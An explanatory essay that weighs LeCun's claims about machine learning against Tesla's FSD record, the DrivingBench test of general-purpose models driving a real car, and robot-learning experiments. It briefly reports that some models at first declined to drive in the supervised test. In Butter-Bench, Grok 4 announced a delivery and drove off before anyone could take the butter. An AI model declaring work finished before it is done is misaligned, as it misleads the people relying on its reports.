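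The mileage is growing quickly, though it isn't always clear what Tesla counts. Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, reported the first million in early September. The total was almost 2 million in the third-quarter results and passed 6 million on 24 November. Eight days later, Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles without saying whether that included supervised miles. To drive 4 million miles in eight days, each of 1,300 vehicles would have to average about 385 miles a day, so the last two totals probably measure different things.

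In October, the service still had limits on its hours, road speeds and weather, all of which Tesla planned to relax by the end of the year. ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026) reports that Elluswamy named technology as the main obstacle to expansion and expected regulation to become the main obstacle in the first half of 2027. His admission rules out the explanation that the cars are ready and only the law is delaying expansion.

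### Crash reports and investigations

Tesla counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of supervised driving in the US and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The company compares this with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Tesla calculates the American figure by dividing all miles driven in the country by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one vehicle had to be towed. It counts its own collisions using data from its cars, such as whether the airbags fired. A car can need towing without its airbags firing, so the American figure probably includes milder crashes.

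Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is fairer. On the same type of road, Teslas using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than manually driven Teslas with automatic braking. But owners decide when to switch FSD on, and they seem to use it more on easier roads, since highways account for 63% of FSD miles and only 46% of manual ones. Tesla separates the types of road but can't adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and it warns that the comparison doesn't show that FSD caused the difference.

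More importantly, the supervised record reflects the combined performance of the software and a person. Tesla itself lists the driver's ability to take over among the reasons for the low crash rate. The Virginia teenagers likewise had a good record as learners in large part because a parent sat beside them.

Tesla's robotaxis provide a more direct test, but they have driven far fewer miles. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that they had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin up to February 2026, which it calls about four times the human rate in similar conditions. That probably overstates the difference, because Tesla, like Waymo, must report even minor bumps. The IIHS study found that 78% of reports across all companies described crashes too minor to involve the police. If the same share applies to Tesla, about three crashes remain, or 3.9 per million miles.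 That is close to the study's rate of 3.48 for human drivers in Austin and three times Waymo's overall rate. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 per million miles, and an employee was on board to stop the car for most of the miles driven.

The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. One of them killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another, into reports of cars running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. An analyst asked about the agency's open review on the October 2026 earnings call, according to MundoNow. Cameras work poorly in glare and dust, so the crashes in those conditions may be due more to Tesla's reliance on cameras than to how its software learns. Failures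 at red lights are harder to explain away, because red lights are among the most common things in the data.

### Ten years of forecasts

Musk has predicted full autonomy many times since 2016, usually for the following year or sooner.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the drive by then |
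| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First rides in June 2025; about 1,300 vehicles now |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators allow it | Tesla missed the date by a wide margin |
| By February 2026 | Safe unsupervised driving will need roughly 10 billion miles of data | 18 billion miles; owners must still supervise |

The last of these forecasts bears most directly on LeCun's argument, because it names an amount of data. According to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026), Musk chose the figure because of the "long tail" of rare, complex driving situations. Electrek accuses him of moving the goalposts from an earlier 6 billion. But in his 2016 plan for the company, Musk gave 6 billion miles as the amount he thought regulators around the world would require, so the two figures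 aren't quite comparable. The fleet has now passed both.

Tesla's Elluswamy now expects unsupervised driving to reach customers' cars in about the second quarter of 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*. Cars with the older Hardware 3 computer can't support it, however much data Tesla collects, so at least part of the delay comes from computing power in the car.

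### The march of nines

Karpathy explained such delays on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, calling the work a "march of nines". A demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time has its first nine, and the next steps are 99%, 99.9% and so on. Each step removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, and Karpathy said each takes about the same amount of work. He thought the team had got through perhaps two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

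Tesla tested FSD on fixed routes in six European cities. FSD passed 99.9% of the tests for yielding to cyclists, 99.7% of those at crosswalks, 99.2% at intersections and 98.9% at roundabouts, where it failed about one test in 91. Tesla says that none of the failures was critical for safety.

Matching human drivers takes many more nines. In the cities where Waymo operates, people have about four police-reportable crashes per million miles, so they drive 99.9996% of their miles without one, which is more than five nines. Suppose a car makes one mistake every 1,000 miles that would cause such a crash if nobody stepped in. An owner who drives 30 miles a day would see this about once a month, and might reasonably think the system was nearly finished. But the system would have only three nines, and would need to make about 250 times fewer mistakes to match people. This makes Musk's optimism easier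 to understand, although he should have become more cautious after ten years of it.

The nines also show why more miles may help less and less. Suppose that each further nine depends on situations ten times rarer than the last. Then a company needs ten times as many miles to collect the same number of examples. Tesla's supervised mileage, by the yearly totals that Teslarati gives, came to about 0.76 billion by the end of 2023, so it has since grown 24-fold, enough for

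log₁₀(24) ≈ 1.4 nines.

The next nine of reliability would take 180 billion miles. At the current pace of about a billion miles every three weeks, that would take more than nine years. Tesla can shorten the wait by searching data from human-driven miles for rare events or by simulating them, but then its progress depends on how it uses the data as well as how much it has.

### Too little data or the wrong way to learn

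LeCun takes Tesla's record as confirmation that data can't replace a better way of learning. The record of new drivers in Virginia partly supports him. They had one crash per 7,800 miles alone, which is nearly four nines (99.99%) of reliability per mile. They can't have reached that level by collecting examples of rare events, because they would have met hardly any during practice. They already had most of what they relied on before their first lesson.

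That still leaves open whether they had a better method or were just better prepared. Tesla's defenders can also point out that new drivers go on improving for years, so people are slow to reach the last nines of reliability too. And the software has kept improving. Eighteen months ago every robotaxi had an employee on board, and now some have no steering wheel. If Karpathy is right that every nine takes the same amount of work, a company with a working method would still miss date after date if it kept underestimating how many nines were left.

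Tesla's record is strong evidence against the simplest version of Musk's view, that unsupervised driving arrives once the fleet has driven enough miles. It is much weaker evidence against learning from data in general, because Tesla trained on only part of what its cars' cameras captured, and the trained models had to run on computers small enough to fit in a car.

How often drivers have to take over from the software would be better evidence. If Tesla published that rate for each version, along with the amount of training data used, outsiders could see whether ten times more data still cuts the rate tenfold. If the rate levelled off while the data kept growing, that would favour LeCun's view. The public counter can't show this because it doesn't record whether the driver had to step in.

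Whether more data would help also depends on the kind of mistake. If the remaining failures are mostly rare events, like a mattress falling off a truck, then Tesla lacks examples, which more driving or better simulation could supply. But if the cars still run red lights after billions of miles in cities, more of the same data seems unlikely to fix the problem.

A test in an unfamiliar place would help too. Tesla reports that its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by the software. That would be good evidence of general skill if the network had trained only on American driving, but Tesla doesn't say how much European driving its training included, and an engineer sat at the wheel throughout.

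The most direct experiment would keep the recordings the same and change the method. Tesla may already be running a version of this. Its simulator predicts what the cameras will see after each action, which makes it a world model in LeCun's sense, but Tesla uses it to train the driving software, while LeCun wants the software to plan with it. If practice in the simulator added the next few nines of reliability using recordings Tesla already had, LeCun would have been wrong about Tesla's prospects but largely right that its cars needed a world model.

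### Tesla on the five measures

| Measure | Tesla |
|---|---|
| Prior experience | No earlier life; a network and a set of eight cameras that engineers chose for driving |
| Task-specific practice | 18.0 billion supervised miles, or about 470 million hours; about a billion more hours a year of people driving by hand; the share used in training is unpublished |
| Conditions handled | With a person watching, most roads in at least seven countries; with nobody in the car, parts of a few American cities, with limits on hours, speed and weather as of October 2026 |
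| Reliability | One major collision per 5.3 million miles with a person watching; 14 reported crashes in about 800,000 robotaxi miles to February 2026, mostly with an employee on board |
| Breadth of other skills | None shown beyond driving |

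## General-purpose models at the wheel of a real car

Waymo's and Tesla's systems only drive, so their limits are little evidence of how well a general-purpose model would drive. In September 2026, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler) gave four general-purpose models control of a Toyota Corolla's steering, accelerator and brakes, and had each try to drive a short course between cones. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the end, on its second attempt.

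The other three were OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.6. People mostly use such models to write code, analyse documents and answer questions. Phonandroid's *ChatGPT peut conduire une Toyota Corolla à votre place, sans entraînement* reports that Ramabadran thinks it very unlikely that their makers trained them specifically to drive a real car. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't be sure. The data for all four models almost certainly included a great deal of text about driving.

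### The course and the controls

The course ran for about 130 metres through an empty car park in the San Francisco Bay Area. It was shaped like an upside-down U, with straights, gentle bends, a left turn and right turns, and ended in a bay of 7 by 5 metres. Small coloured cones marked a corridor 8 metres wide, more than four times the car's width, according to *刚刚，GPT-6开真车考过了科目二！* from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻.

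According to that article's headline, GPT-6 has passed "Subject Two", the closed-course part of the Chinese driving test. *不用专门训练自动驾驶，GPT-6 Astra已经能开真车了？* (2026), from another Chinese site, 凤凰网, objects that the course didn't follow any country's test. It was closest to the first part of Ohio's road test, which uses a set of markers.

The models ran in distant data centres and reached the car through a laptop and a phone's mobile connection. In the car, a $999 device called a comma four ran openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that can work the Corolla's controls. Each model had three commands:

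- The first returned current camera images, along with readings such as the car's speed and steering angle.
- The second set the car moving. The model chose forward or reverse, how far to turn the wheel, how fast to go and for how long, and had to add a short written reason.
- The third stopped the car at once.

Openpilot converted these choices into steering, acceleration and braking, so the models didn't have to calculate how hard to press the pedals. The car kept following the last command while a model worked on the next one, and braked if the command expired before a new one arrived. A model therefore had to allow for how far the car would travel before its next decision took effect.

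The models could choose speeds between 0.5 and 3.5 metres per second, or about 2 to 13 kilometres an hour. A researcher sat in the driver's seat with a foot over the brake and intervened if the car came too close to a cone or a kerb. Some models, Astra in particular, at first declined to drive a real car.

Each model had up to three attempts, all in one continuous conversation. After an attempt, the model had to review what had gone wrong, and the car went back to the start. Ramabadran and colleagues scored each attempt by how far the car got along the centre line of the course while staying within 4 metres of it. A collision ended the attempt, but the progress made before it still counted.

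### Results

| Model | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt | Distance driven in the best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49% | 100% | Not needed | 134.7 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9% | 10% | 45% | 73.7 m |
| Grok 4.6 | 8% | 11% | 10% | 22.6 m |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 6% | 15.0 to 17.1 m |

Astra's successful attempt took 5 minutes and 22 seconds, at an average speed of

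134.7 m / 322 s ≈ 0.42 m/s,

or 1.5 kilometres an hour. That is less than a third of walking pace, and a little slower than ALVINN drove through the woods in 1989. A person would have needed less than a minute, according to Phonandroid. It wasn't a tidy drive either. Focus.ua's *ИИ не смог управлять даже Corolla* reports that the car went wide on the right turn and nearly left the course just before the finish.

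Eight of the 11 attempts ended within the first 11% of the course, around the first turn. The cars in these attempts often travelled further than the distance they were credited with. In its last attempt, Sol drove 17.1 metres but got credit for only about 8, presumably because the rest was outside the corridor.

### What changed between Astra's two attempts

In its first attempt, Astra raised the speed to as much as 1.5 metres per second on a straight and then began the next turn too late. It identified this mistake in its review, according to Auto.cz's *Obecná AI poprvé odřídila skutečné auto do cíle*. In the second attempt, it kept the commanded speed to 0.8 metres per second or less, started its turns earlier and used the maximum permitted steering in 20 of its 24 commands. The car covered about 5.6 metres per command, down from 8.4 in the first attempt.

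Going slower helped because Astra looked at a new image only every five or six seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the car moves about 8 metres between images, which is the width of the corridor. At 0.8 metres per second, it moves about 4.4 metres, so Astra is more likely to correct a steering error before the car hits the cones.

This is an example of in-context learning, in which a model improves within one session without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The images, commands and review from the first attempt were still in the conversation, so Astra could use them when it chose its next commands. A new conversation would include nothing about the course or the earlier mistake unless someone added it. Wayve's Twizy could keep what it learned because its software adjusted the network's weights after every episode.

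In-context learning has a compensating advantage, which is relevant to LeCun's complaint that a reinforcement learner gets little feedback. After one failure, Astra could look back at what it had seen and done and work out that it had gone too fast and turned too late. The parents in Virginia gave their teenagers much the same advice about slowing down before a turn.

Chance could also explain part of the improvement, since a model's answers vary from run to run. Astra's second attempt might have gone better even without the first. This is less likely because Astra made exactly the driving changes it had proposed in its review, and Fable also did much better by its third attempt. But Grok and Sol reviewed their failures too and made almost no progress. A clean test would be to run Astra many times in fresh conversations and compare those first attempts with second attempts.

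Even if Astra learned from its failure, it may have learned mainly about this one course, since the cones stayed in the same place. Moving them between attempts would show whether Astra could apply what it learned to different bends.

### Why the other models failed

The models had more trouble working out where the course went than following it. The researchers named perception as the main difficulty, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină*. Grok mistook a gap between two cones on the outer edge for a gate it had to pass through, and drove straight off the course after two commands. It later said that the camera's perspective had made the car look narrower than it was, and that routes that looked clear had led to a planter, a wall or a cone.

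Sol wrongly decided that the colour of a cone showed which side of the course it marked. 4troxoi.gr's *Έβαλαν το ChatGPT να οδηγήσει αυτοκίνητο* points out that the instructions had explicitly warned against this assumption. A false rule about the colours would mislead a model at every cone, whereas a model that misreads one picture may recover when it sees the next.

Models that did see the turn often steered too little, or gave a command that lasted so long that the car was still going straight when it should have been turning. They failed at controlling the car, which people learn quickly, though the models had only minutes to practise.

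They were also very slow. Openpilot's own driving model, which is built for the job, makes a new calculation 20 times a second. Astra took a fresh look every five or six seconds, and its 24 commands in 322 seconds work out at one every 13 seconds. At a city speed of 25 miles an hour, or about 11.2 metres per second, a car travels

11.2 × 5.5 ≈ 62 m

between two of Astra's looks, compared with 0.56 metres between two of openpilot's calculations. If a child ran into the road 30 metres ahead, the car could reach her before Astra had seen her. Better judgement wouldn't solve this problem, but faster computing might. Some of the delay came from the mobile connection and from the time that the model spent reasoning, and engineers can reduce both.

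Auto.cz suggests that a general-purpose model could instead become one layer of a system designed for driving, while faster software operates the controls. In a Waymo, for instance, it might take over some of the remote staff's work, which doesn't require reacting within a twentieth of a second.

### Knowing the rules of the road

Language models could pass a driving theory test well before one of them finished a cone course. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, correctly answered 88.21% of more than 700 multiple-choice questions from the British theory test. It was the only model in that comparison to reach the British pass mark of 86%. Learners also have to spot developing hazards in video clips, which is closer to what new drivers lack. Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, left the cone course at the first turn three times in a row.

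A year later, *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) introduced DriveQA, a larger set of text and picture questions about traffic rules, signs and right of way, including cases that rarely appear in recordings of real driving. The models of that time had trouble with variations in signs and with spatial layouts. The trouble with spatial layouts looks relevant to DrivingBench, because driving a cone course involves almost no traffic rules and depends almost entirely on spatial layout.

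Fine-tuning on DriveQA made the models more accurate, especially at recognising regulatory signs and deciding what to do at intersections. Wei and colleagues also found that training on these questions first improved results on nuScenes and BDD, two collections of real driving data. So knowledge of the rules seems to help with tasks based on real roads. But these tests use recorded data, so a model's errors don't affect the car.

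### One finish in eleven attempts

DrivingBench ran only one conversation with each model, which is too little to rank them with any confidence. Suppose that all four were equally capable and each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success. The chance of at least one finish in the 12 attempts available would be

1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%.

Astra's finish alone could easily be luck, but its failed first attempt makes that less likely, because it still got further than any other model's best attempt. The models also worked through different programs (Codex for the two from OpenAI, Claude Code for Fable and Cursor for Grok), which may account for some of the differences in their results. Chip.pl's *Modele językowe dostały do prowadzenia prawdziwy samochód* (2026) reports that Ramabadran and colleagues want tests with many more runs and different routes.

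华尔街见闻 draws a much bolder conclusion, that Tesla's driving data may no longer protect it from competitors. It contrasts Tesla's 12 billion miles with a chat model that could do some of the same driving without ever having practised. The comparison is mistaken because Tesla needs those miles to handle rare events and reach extremely high reliability, and driving through an empty car park at walking pace requires neither.

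The Twizy is a fairer comparison. It drove 196 metres before it could follow its lane without help. Astra had driven only 67 metres before it completed a course that required sharper vision, though at a much lower speed. Unlike the Twizy's network, Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text and many images. This makes Astra more like the teenager than the earlier machines were, because it had a long general preparation followed by very little practice, which went quickly.

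That is some support for the view that prior experience explains much of how quickly a teenager learns to drive. It counts more against LeCun's complaint about learning than against his complaint about performance, which DrivingBench supports. He assumed that a general-purpose model couldn't do what specialised driving systems can't, and the best of these four models is far behind any Waymo. Astra's finish also doesn't refute his claim that text is the wrong preparation for driving, because Astra learned from images too, and the models that failed did so mostly because they misread what the cameras showed.

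The experiment also resembles Byrnes's proposed test, with broad experience followed by 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. Astra's instructions ran to fewer than 600 words. But it had minutes of practice, and in-context learning would be hard to stretch to 30 hours. The successful attempt and the review after it used 6.6 million tokens, the small units into which a model breaks text and images. At that rate, even LeCun's 20 hours would take

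6.6 million × (1,200 min / 5.37 min) ≈ 1.5 billion tokens.

Much of this is probably the model rereading the same conversation, so the total would grow even faster as the conversation got longer. Eventually an engineer would have to store the lessons another way, such as by fine-tuning the model on its own drives. DrivingBench stopped after Astra's first finish, so it doesn't show whether Astra would have kept improving with more practice or stayed a slow, clumsy driver.

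### General-purpose models on the five measures

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Prior experience | Pretraining on a vast range of text and images; no known training for driving | The same kind of pretraining |
| Task-specific practice | One failed attempt of 67 m before it finished | Three attempts each, 48 to 119 m in total |
| Conditions handled | One cone course of about 130 m in an empty car park, at 1.5 km/h on average | The first 6% to 45% of the same course |
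| Reliability | One finish in two attempts, with a person ready to brake | No finish in nine attempts |
| Breadth of other skills | Very wide: writing code, analysing documents, answering questions on most subjects | Very wide |

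## Robots and the tasks a child can do

GPT-6 Astra had to choose little more than a steering angle and a speed, whereas a robot that clears a table has to find, grasp, lift and put down dozens of objects of different shapes. Housework is LeCun's second example of what machines can't do. In a July post, LeCun (2026) complained that no domestic robot can do what a 10-year-old does "the first time we ask them". By November, his example was an untrained eight-year-old.

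With this example, the argument no longer depends on the 20 hours of practice. A robot that learns to load a dishwasher after an hour of training still fails, because the child needed no training for that task. But a 10-year-old has already been awake for about 51,000 hours, counted in the same way as for the teenage driver, and has spent many of them handling cups, spoons and doors.

### The coffee test

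The best-known test of this kind comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In 2007 he predicted that a robot would never be able to make a cup of coffee, though a person can usually work an unfamiliar machine without trouble (Gunz, *The robot coffee test*, 2026). In the current version, a robot has to enter a house it has never seen, find the kitchen, work out which tools and ingredients it needs, and make the coffee.

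No robot is known to have passed. A forecasting site gave a 56% chance that one would pass before 2029, but the question is undated.

Robots have managed parts of the test. In March 2025, the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics PhD student develops an AI powered coffee making robot* (2025) announced a robotic arm that makes coffee in a busy kitchen. It takes spoken instructions, looks for a mug, and works out how to open unfamiliar types of drawers, according to The Engineer's *AI robot prepares coffee and adapts to real world challenges*. But the arm doesn't have to enter an unfamiliar house and find the kitchen. More recent robots from the start-up Physical Intelligence have made espresso and followed instructions in unfamiliar kitchens, but in separate experiments.

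*Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a post on LessWrong, describes a version of the test in which a person acts as the robot's body, sending photographs to a language model and following its instructions. One reader reported that Gemini 3 Pro passed easily in their apartment, while Claude Opus 4.5 did worse. This is a single anecdote, and the person supplies many skills that the model doesn't have to specify, such as gripping a cup without crushing it. Still, it suggests that knowing how to make coffee is no longer the main obstacle.

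### Learning from video before practice

LeCun wants robots to learn a world model mainly by watching, and then to plan with it. In his conversation with Manyika, he explains that a robot could start from a goal and search for actions that lead there, even in a situation nobody trained it for.

A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is limited, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract description of the scene that leaves out whatever can't be predicted. He compares this to the gas law in physics, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules.

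The main test of the idea on robots is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, built at Meta (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025). JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture. The training has two stages.

In the first, the model watches more than a million hours of internet video. The software cuts each clip into small blocks and hides some of them. One network, the encoder E, turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers. A second, the predictor P, then estimates the numbers that belong to the hidden blocks. Training reduces the difference

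|P(E(visible blocks)) − E′(hidden blocks)|,

where E′ is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that looks at the whole clip and supplies the correct answers. Without some precaution, the encoder could give the same numbers for every clip. The predictor would then always be right but would have learned nothing, a failure that researchers call collapse. The slow copy, which this training step doesn't adjust directly, helps to prevent it.

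After this stage, the model can fill in missing parts of a scene, but it cannot predict the effects of its own actions. In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. They also recorded the gripper's position, its angle and how far it was open in each frame, and treated the change in these measurements from one frame to the next as the action. The predictor learned to predict the numbers the encoder would produce after each action. The researchers did not give it labels for the task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded.

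To make the arm do something, a researcher gives it a photograph of the desired result. The software then looks for the action a that minimises

|P(a, current view) − E(goal photograph)|.

It tries 800 candidate actions, keeps the best, tries new ones close to those, and repeats this ten times. The arm carries out the chosen action, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again. Each search takes 16 seconds, and each action moves the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres. Picking up a cup and putting it down elsewhere takes up to 18 actions, or

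18 × 16 s = 288 s,

which is nearly five minutes of planning alone.

### What the arm could do

Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that hadn't contributed to its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that copies demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million recorded robot movements, and then on the whole collection that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from. Each figure below is the share of successful trials out of 20.

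| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a given place | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did better than Octo at nearly everything, with far less robot data. But the two models differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on video. It is also a little odd that the arm picked up and moved a box in 65% of trials but grasped one in only 25%, since moving a box requires grasping it first.

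A comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video frames, bears more directly on LeCun's point about abstraction. Cosmos had trained on 20 million hours of video, and the researchers adapted it to the same robot data. It needed four minutes to plan each action and never managed to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. Its slowness may explain some of this failure, since in those four minutes it could try only 80 candidates at a time instead of 800. But a robot in a kitchen also has to be fast, which gives an advantage to a model that skips the details.

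The arm also needed help that a child would not need. For the longer tasks, a person had to supply two photographs of intermediate steps as well as one of the result. The researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. The model's predictions also get worse the further ahead they extend, which is the same compounding error that affected the early driving systems.

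V-JEPA 2's training hours fit LeCun's account of the teenager quite well. It watched video for a long time, then needed about as many hours of robot data as a British learner spends practising for the driving test. But it watched for 20 times as long as a 10-year-old has been awake, and learned only simple tasks such as moving a cup. If children's abilities come from watching, they learn far more from each hour than V-JEPA 2 does. But watching may matter less than LeCun thinks, and the child may have learned more from ten years of picking things up.

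LeCun has since taken this research to his own company, AMI Labs. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still uses V-JEPA 2 to illustrate the shift from reconstructing every detail of a video to predicting only what is predictable and relevant.

### Copying people on a large scale

Physical Intelligence and its competitor Generalist AI rely on much more experience with physical tasks. They train one large network, called a policy, to turn camera images directly into movements, mostly by imitating people. Researchers call such a network a vision-language-action model if it starts out as a model of images and text and also takes written instructions.

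For example, Physical Intelligence's model of April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026) started as a small Google model that had already learned from images and text. The researchers trained it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, videos of people doing chores, and material from the web. They also included recordings of robots failing. A network that copies both good and bad attempts normally ends up performing somewhere between the two. To prevent this, they labelled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the robot, they ask for high speed, a score of 5 and no mistakes. The failures are useful because they show the robot in awkward positions that a skilled operator would never get into, much like the images of an off-centre van that Pomerleau had to fake.

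On laundry, espresso and box folding, this one model matched earlier models that the company had trained separately for each job by reinforcement learning. Those tasks were in its training data. Ai and colleagues also tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in that data, with instructions of three to six steps, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. It followed these instructions much more often than the company's previous models did.

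Physical Intelligence also had the model fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which it had no folding data. The model succeeded 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM like generalization flaws included*. The company asked the people who had recorded its folding demonstrations on another robot to try the same job by remote control. They had an average of 375 hours of experience operating robots, but had never folded shirts with these arms. Their success rate matched the model's, according to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026).

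This comparison helps to separate the limits of a robot's learning from the limits of its hardware. If skilled people operating the same arms do no better, a good part of the difficulty lies in the arms. LeCun's 10-year-old has much better hands than any of these robots, so a robot that fails at something she can do didn't necessarily fail because of how it learned.

The model had more trouble with an air fryer. When the researchers told it to load a sweet potato, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, the researchers trained it on the instructions, and it could then do the task without a coach. In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, the researcher Lucy Shi recalls that an early attempt succeeded 5% of the time, and that the rate rose to 95% after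 half an hour spent improving the explanation of the task.

The robot failed by LeCun's standard, since it couldn't do the job the first time anyone asked. A 10-year-old who had never seen an air fryer might need an explanation too, though probably only one. Physical Intelligence searched the training data for the source of the robot's knowledge and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, plus some data from another laboratory. None of this data closely resembled what the robot did with the sweet potato, so the robot had probably combined parts of several other skills.

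### Half a million hours, then one

Generalist AI has published clearer figures on how much practice its model had. Its *GEN-1* describes a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of physical interaction, none of it recorded by robots. The company then used about one hour of robot data for each task it demonstrated. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), the model succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks, compared with about 64% for its predecessor.

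An hour is much less than the 20 hours a teenager takes to learn to drive, though the tasks are also much smaller than driving. Half a million hours is about ten times as long as a 10-year-old has been awake, but that ratio is far smaller than those in LeCun's argument about cars.

The company has since further reduced the practice its robots need. IoT Tech News (2026) reports that GEN-1.5, announced in August, can learn a new task in context from a single demonstration lasting a few seconds. But the tasks are short and simple, and the success rates are modest.

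Housework demands much more than this, because a chore consists of many small tasks in a row. Suppose that clearing a table means moving 20 things, and that the robot never gets a second try. If it succeeds with each thing 99% of the time, it will clear the whole table in

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

of its attempts. At 80% per item, it would manage only about 1%. Real robots can often try again after dropping something, so these figures are too low, but they show why a good demonstration with one object says little about a finished chore.

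The success rates for both companies' models come from the companies themselves. Work for paying customers is a harder test, and robots still need human help with it. Physical Intelligence's earlier model, π0.6, ran a laundry robot at a commercial cleaner's without assistance 92% of the time, or all but about five minutes in every hour, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). One customer told Physical Intelligence that the model had made life easier for the customer's "remote intervention team", which helps robots roughly as Waymo's remote staff help its cars.

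### A world model on the other side

Physical Intelligence has also adopted part of LeCun's idea. While the robot works, a second network, which Ai and colleagues call a world model, can generate a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the main model guides the robot toward that result. These pictures helped the robot handle unusual requests, such as picking up the object one would use to eat soup.

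The automatically generated drawings serve the same purpose as the photographs of each step that people had to supply for V-JEPA 2. LeCun would probably object that the network produces whole images, which he considers the wrong way to predict the world. Unlike his planner, it also doesn't compare the outcomes of many possible actions. But the two approaches are more similar than his criticism of current methods suggests.

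### Passing the butter

Some robots divide the work between two models. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model plans and another turns the plan into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tries out language models in real jobs, tested only the planning. The robot was small and had wheels but no arms, so the models only had to decide where to drive, when to take a photograph and what to say to people.

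Sharrock and colleagues split the task of delivering butter in an office into parts, such as finding the packages by the door, picking out the one that probably held butter, and waiting until somebody had taken it. They ran each part and the complete delivery five times with every model. Three people did the same tasks through a web page with the same controls as the models, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand.

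People completed 95% of the tasks on average. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40%, and GPT-5 completed 30%. Google's planner for robots, Gemini ER 1.5, completed 27%, so extra training for work with robots hadn't helped. The models did worst at tasks that depend on noticing other people. When the person they were looking for had left his usual place, none of them realised this and asked where he was. Grok 4 drove back to its charger six seconds after it announced the delivery, before anyone could have taken the butter.

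The robot's body can't explain this gap, since people did well with the same wheels and cameras. In shirt folding, however, people and the model did equally well, which points to the robot's body as the limit. Together, the results suggest that in late 2025 the models still lacked some ordinary good sense about rooms and people, and that clumsy arms were a separate problem. But the models in Butter-Bench are now more than a year old, and newer ones have improved quickly at other robot tasks.

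### Fetching a beach ball

In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, split into two teams and tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with access to Claude finished its tasks in about half the time the other team took. The model they used, Claude Opus 4.1, couldn't do the work by itself.

Ten months after that experiment, a newer model could do most of it. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the programming tasks with no human help beyond plugging in a laptop and approving its commands. The four tasks that both human teams had finished took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 on its own less than 10 minutes.

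Claude still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program got the robot dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but with too little control. The human teams' programs had failed at this too. With a hand controller and some practice, though, people could nudge the ball back, because they saw at once when it rolled off course and corrected it. The result is an example of Moravec's paradox, since Claude was fastest at connecting sensors and writing code but failed at the part that looks like play.

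A larger set of tests confirms that the models depend on other software to handle movement. In *Claude plays robotics*, also from Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several companies' language models directly control a simulated robot arm in kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The best completed 5.5% of the tasks, and many completed none. All of them did far better when a vision-language-action model proposed the movements, but on familiar tasks they still did worse than that model did alone, because they overruled it when it was right. On three new tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do at all, the strongest language model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a fair share.

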